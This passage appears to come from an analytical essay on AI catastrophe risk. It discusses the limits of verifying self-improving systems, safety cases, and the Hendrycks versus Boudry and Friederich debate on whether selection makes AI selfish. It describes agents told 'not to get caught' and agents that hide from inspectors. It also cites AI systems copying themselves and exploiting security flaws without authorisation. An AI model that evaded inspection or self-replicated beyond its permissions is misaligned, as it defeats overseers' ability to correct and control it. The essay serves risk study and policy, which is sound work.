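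Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a single finite system may be possible to check in principle but take far too long in practice, and that no algorithm can check all finite systems. When a system rewrites itself, no algorithm can always tell from the safety of the present version whether the next will be safe. Having a second AI supervise the first does not solve this, since a supervisor general enough for the job would itself need checking. The paper concludes that developers can guarantee lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

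The proof applies only to an algorithm that must give the right answer about every system and every change, so it does not show that self-improvement can never be safe. Developers could use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject any change it cannot prove safe. They would lose some safe and useful improvements, which is the kind of sacrifice that Gumbau Mezquita says any such restriction involves.

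For today's large models, a more immediate and bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem is that nobody knows how to define the property precisely. "Has no dangerous ability" is too vague to prove, unlike "never prints the word EMPTY". Fox treats this as a separate problem that people would have to solve before they could prove anything about what they want from a machine.

### What do safety cases add?

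A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A capability evaluation can be part of the evidence, but the safety case must also explain why the evidence is sufficient and what it assumes.

Suppose the heating company has to show that its controller will not reveal to strangers when a house is empty. It could try to show that the controller cannot detect people, which would be difficult for the reasons already given. Or it could show that the controller has no network connection and deletes its readings every night. The second argument does not require a list of everything the controller can do, so it holds even for some abilities the engineers have not thought of.

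This is the main advantage of safety cases for unintended capabilities. They also make it easier to see when an argument no longer holds. If the company later connects the controller to a phone app, its safety case no longer applies, even though the controller has not changed. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend repeating evaluations when a system gets new tools, users or responsibilities.

A safety case can still be wrong, because somebody may have overlooked a connection or the reviewers may share the mistaken assumptions of the people who wrote it. Containment can also fail without the system breaking out. Operators may give it broad access for convenience, and people can carry out harmful advice from a model that produces only text.

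### Who would use the capability harmfully?

In the simplest case, a person uses the capability to do harm. A burglar can use the controller's records whether or not the controller has aims of its own. A model that attacks a hospital's computers at a criminal's request is doing what its user wants. Sienicki and Sienicki list harmful use by people as a separate route to catastrophe, along with unsafe decisions by organisations and competition between them. None of these routes requires the AI to be hostile or conscious, or to misunderstand its instructions.

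Developers can reduce misuse by restricting who has access to a system, but only for abilities they know about. An unintended capability may therefore be especially exposed to misuse if outsiders discover it first. However, a criminal would still have to discover it and turn it into a working attack.

The other possibility is that the AI uses the capability harmfully without anyone asking it to. This could happen if the AI had a harmful aim, as in case D, where a design AI aims to obtain a record of residents' movements. It could also happen if the AI had only its assigned goal and nobody had ruled out a harmful way of reaching that goal. The dispute about natural selection is over whether competition will give AI systems harmful aims even if no developer intends this.

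### Does selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will probably become selfish, by which he means that they will pursue their own interests with little regard for people. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

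Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how well variants survive and spread. AI development can satisfy all three, because companies build different systems, copy features from the successful ones and abandon the rest. Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell them not to get caught. The agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they tend to perform better, and other companies copy them. Meanwhile, people check the agents less often because months have passed without a mistake.

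A small advantage is enough for a trait to spread if the advantage lasts. Suppose 1% of agents follow the weaker rule, and each of them is copied 2% more than the others in every round of development. They will make up half of all agents after about 232 rounds. But if people also find and remove 5% of them in every round, their number relative to the others is multiplied by 1.02 × 0.95, or about 0.97, each time, and they gradually disappear. The trait therefore spreads unless people select against it strongly enough to cancel its advantage.

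The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, think people usually will. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but so does dog breeding, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. A dog that attacks people is less likely to have puppies, because its owners prevent it from breeding or have it put down. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses a definition that covers all selection but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

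Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated, because companies decide which ones to develop, copy and release. They note that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. An army could breed an AI to be lethal, just as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that truly blind competition between advanced AI systems would be very dangerous.

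Competition between companies does not have to make products less safe. Boudry and Friederich give the examples of aviation and nuclear power, which became safer over time because of regulation and, for airlines, because passengers cared about safety. They admit that AI differs in two important ways: it has far more uses, so regulators have more kinds of failure to consider, and its developers often do not understand how it works. Plant breeders also lacked this understanding, and some varieties of potato became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. This example supports the comparison with domestication, but it also shows that breeders can produce a harmful trait nobody wanted.

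Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In what they call breeder scenarios, people set the standard of success and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios selection arises in an open environment without human control. They fear that AI is moving from breeder towards ecosystem scenarios. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes and answers their objections to the comparison with farm animals.

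Selecting AI for intelligence might make it harder to control, whereas breeding cows for milk and maize for larger ears did not have that effect. Boudry answers this objection with the example of chess programs, which have become much better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example shows that skill does not automatically bring a desire to escape, but chess programs are a weak comparison for general-purpose agents, which can write software and use other computers. An agent can be harder to control because it has more ways around a restriction, even if it has no desire to escape.

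Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and alter an open model, and some users will select for attention-grabbing content or the ability to attack computers. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred plants and animals without a central plan, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will develop the same selfish traits. He is right that this is not blind selection, but his answer does little to rule out a catastrophe, because one dangerous variety could be enough to cause it.

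The most important objection is that imperfect control favors agents that can escape it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. In the example above, if 1% of the agents with the weaker rule also have an inherited trait that hides them from inspectors, these hidden agents start as one agent in 10,000. They keep their 2% advantage, so they make up half of all agents after about 465 rounds. The inspections double the time the weaker rule takes to spread this far, but don't prevent it.

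Boudry and Friederich argue that deception of this kind would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. Charles Ofria's digital organisms provide one, since they started with no selfish motives and evolved under human control, yet still came to evade his test. Ofria eventually fixed the problem, so the case also supports Boudry and Friederich's view that breeders can respond. But he could measure copying rates directly, while AI developers have no comparable measure of selfishness.

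Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about how close AI is to going feral. They see the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites itself, as a step in that direction. Boudry does not, because people chose its tests and none of its agents reproduced outside the experiment. He contrasts it with Tierra, a simulated world in which programs competed for memory and processing time without goals set by people, and some evolved into parasites. The evidence so far fits Boudry's description of the Darwin Gödel Machine better.

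The two sides continued the argument in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which they exploited security flaws to do so without authorisation. They acknowledged that these abilities had not come from evolution, but said the abilities could make uncontrolled evolution possible. They also argued that the possible damage is so great that governments should act before the evidence is complete.

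In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, such as deaths from air pollution where fear of nuclear power kept fossil fuels in use. He also argues that an AI's "goal" is a narrow target set by its programmers, and that it lacks the lasting drives of an evolved animal. He thinks apparent deception in a language model is mostly an imitation of deceptive people in its training text. That may be true, but a model that imitates a fraudster well enough to empty a bank account does the same damage whether or not it has a motive.

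Both sides support a ban on releasing AI agents that can reproduce by themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would need measurable thresholds to apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines a system together with its surroundings. Examining the surroundings would be useful because a model that cannot reproduce by itself might be able to once somebody gives it money and access to servers.

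Boudry and Friederich have shown that selection need not make AI selfish, and that its effects depend on who selects and for what. This does not establish that an AI in charge of its own development would be safe. They say that such an AI would probably plan its improvements, so blind selection would not shape it. But an AI with a harmful aim could plan improvements that served that aim. Their paper deliberately leaves out the separate argument that many goals give a system reasons to seek power.

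### Would anyone stop the harm in time?

Wiener warned that machines can act faster than people can understand them, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". A driver, for example, may hit a wall before reacting to the sight of it. He also used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. If the boy had needed to look up the spell to stop it in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

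How much a delay matters depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a harmful program starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles every hour. Defenders who respond after six hours have to remove 64 copies. After 24 hours there could be nearly 17 million, if the program had found enough computers to run on. Removing 99% of those would still leave about 168,000, so responding within six hours is far more effective.

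People may also be reluctant to stop a system they depend on. If all ten million heating controllers began to misbehave in January, switching them off would leave people without heat. Sienicki and Sienicki add that stopping one part of a system may leave others running, and stopping all of it does not undo damage that has already spread. Automatic limits can help because they take effect before anyone understands the cause. For example, each heater could wait a random number of minutes before turning on, which would prevent a sudden jump in demand whatever the controller had learned.

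Boudry is fairly optimistic about this stage. He expects a long contest between feral AI and its pursuers, with well-behaved AI systems helping the defence. He compares it to the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and thinks extinction would require an AI that improved itself so quickly that nobody could respond.

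The history of computer viruses is evidence that defenders can keep up. It is less reassuring when an ability is unfamiliar and no defence exists yet, or when attackers improve much faster than human programmers. The comparison with parasites also sets a low standard for safety, because a parasite can cause a catastrophe without wiping out its hosts. Plague killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century.

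Stopping in time may also require cooperation between rivals. Some of the people Conitzer met described recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody went ahead, but each party does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Others at the event rejected that description. A company has a selfish reason to hold back if going ahead is likely to destroy everybody, including itself. Rivals who disagree about the danger will therefore also disagree about whether they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

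Even a catastrophe need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the word "existential" for human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. If C is a catastrophe, E is an existential outcome, and Q is the chance of avoiding every such outcome after a catastrophe, then

P(E) = P(C) · (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and Q is 95%, the first term is 0.1%. Stores of food, spare equipment and people who can run essential services by hand would raise Q, whatever caused the catastrophe.

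The last term covers existential outcomes that happen without a disaster. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems that work well, until they no longer had the knowledge or the institutions to take those decisions back. An unintended capability could contribute to this, for example if a system became good at persuading people to rely on it. Faster shutdown procedures would not help, because there would be no emergency to respond to. Preventing this outcome would require people to maintain their ability to run things without the AI, even while that ability seemed unnecessary.
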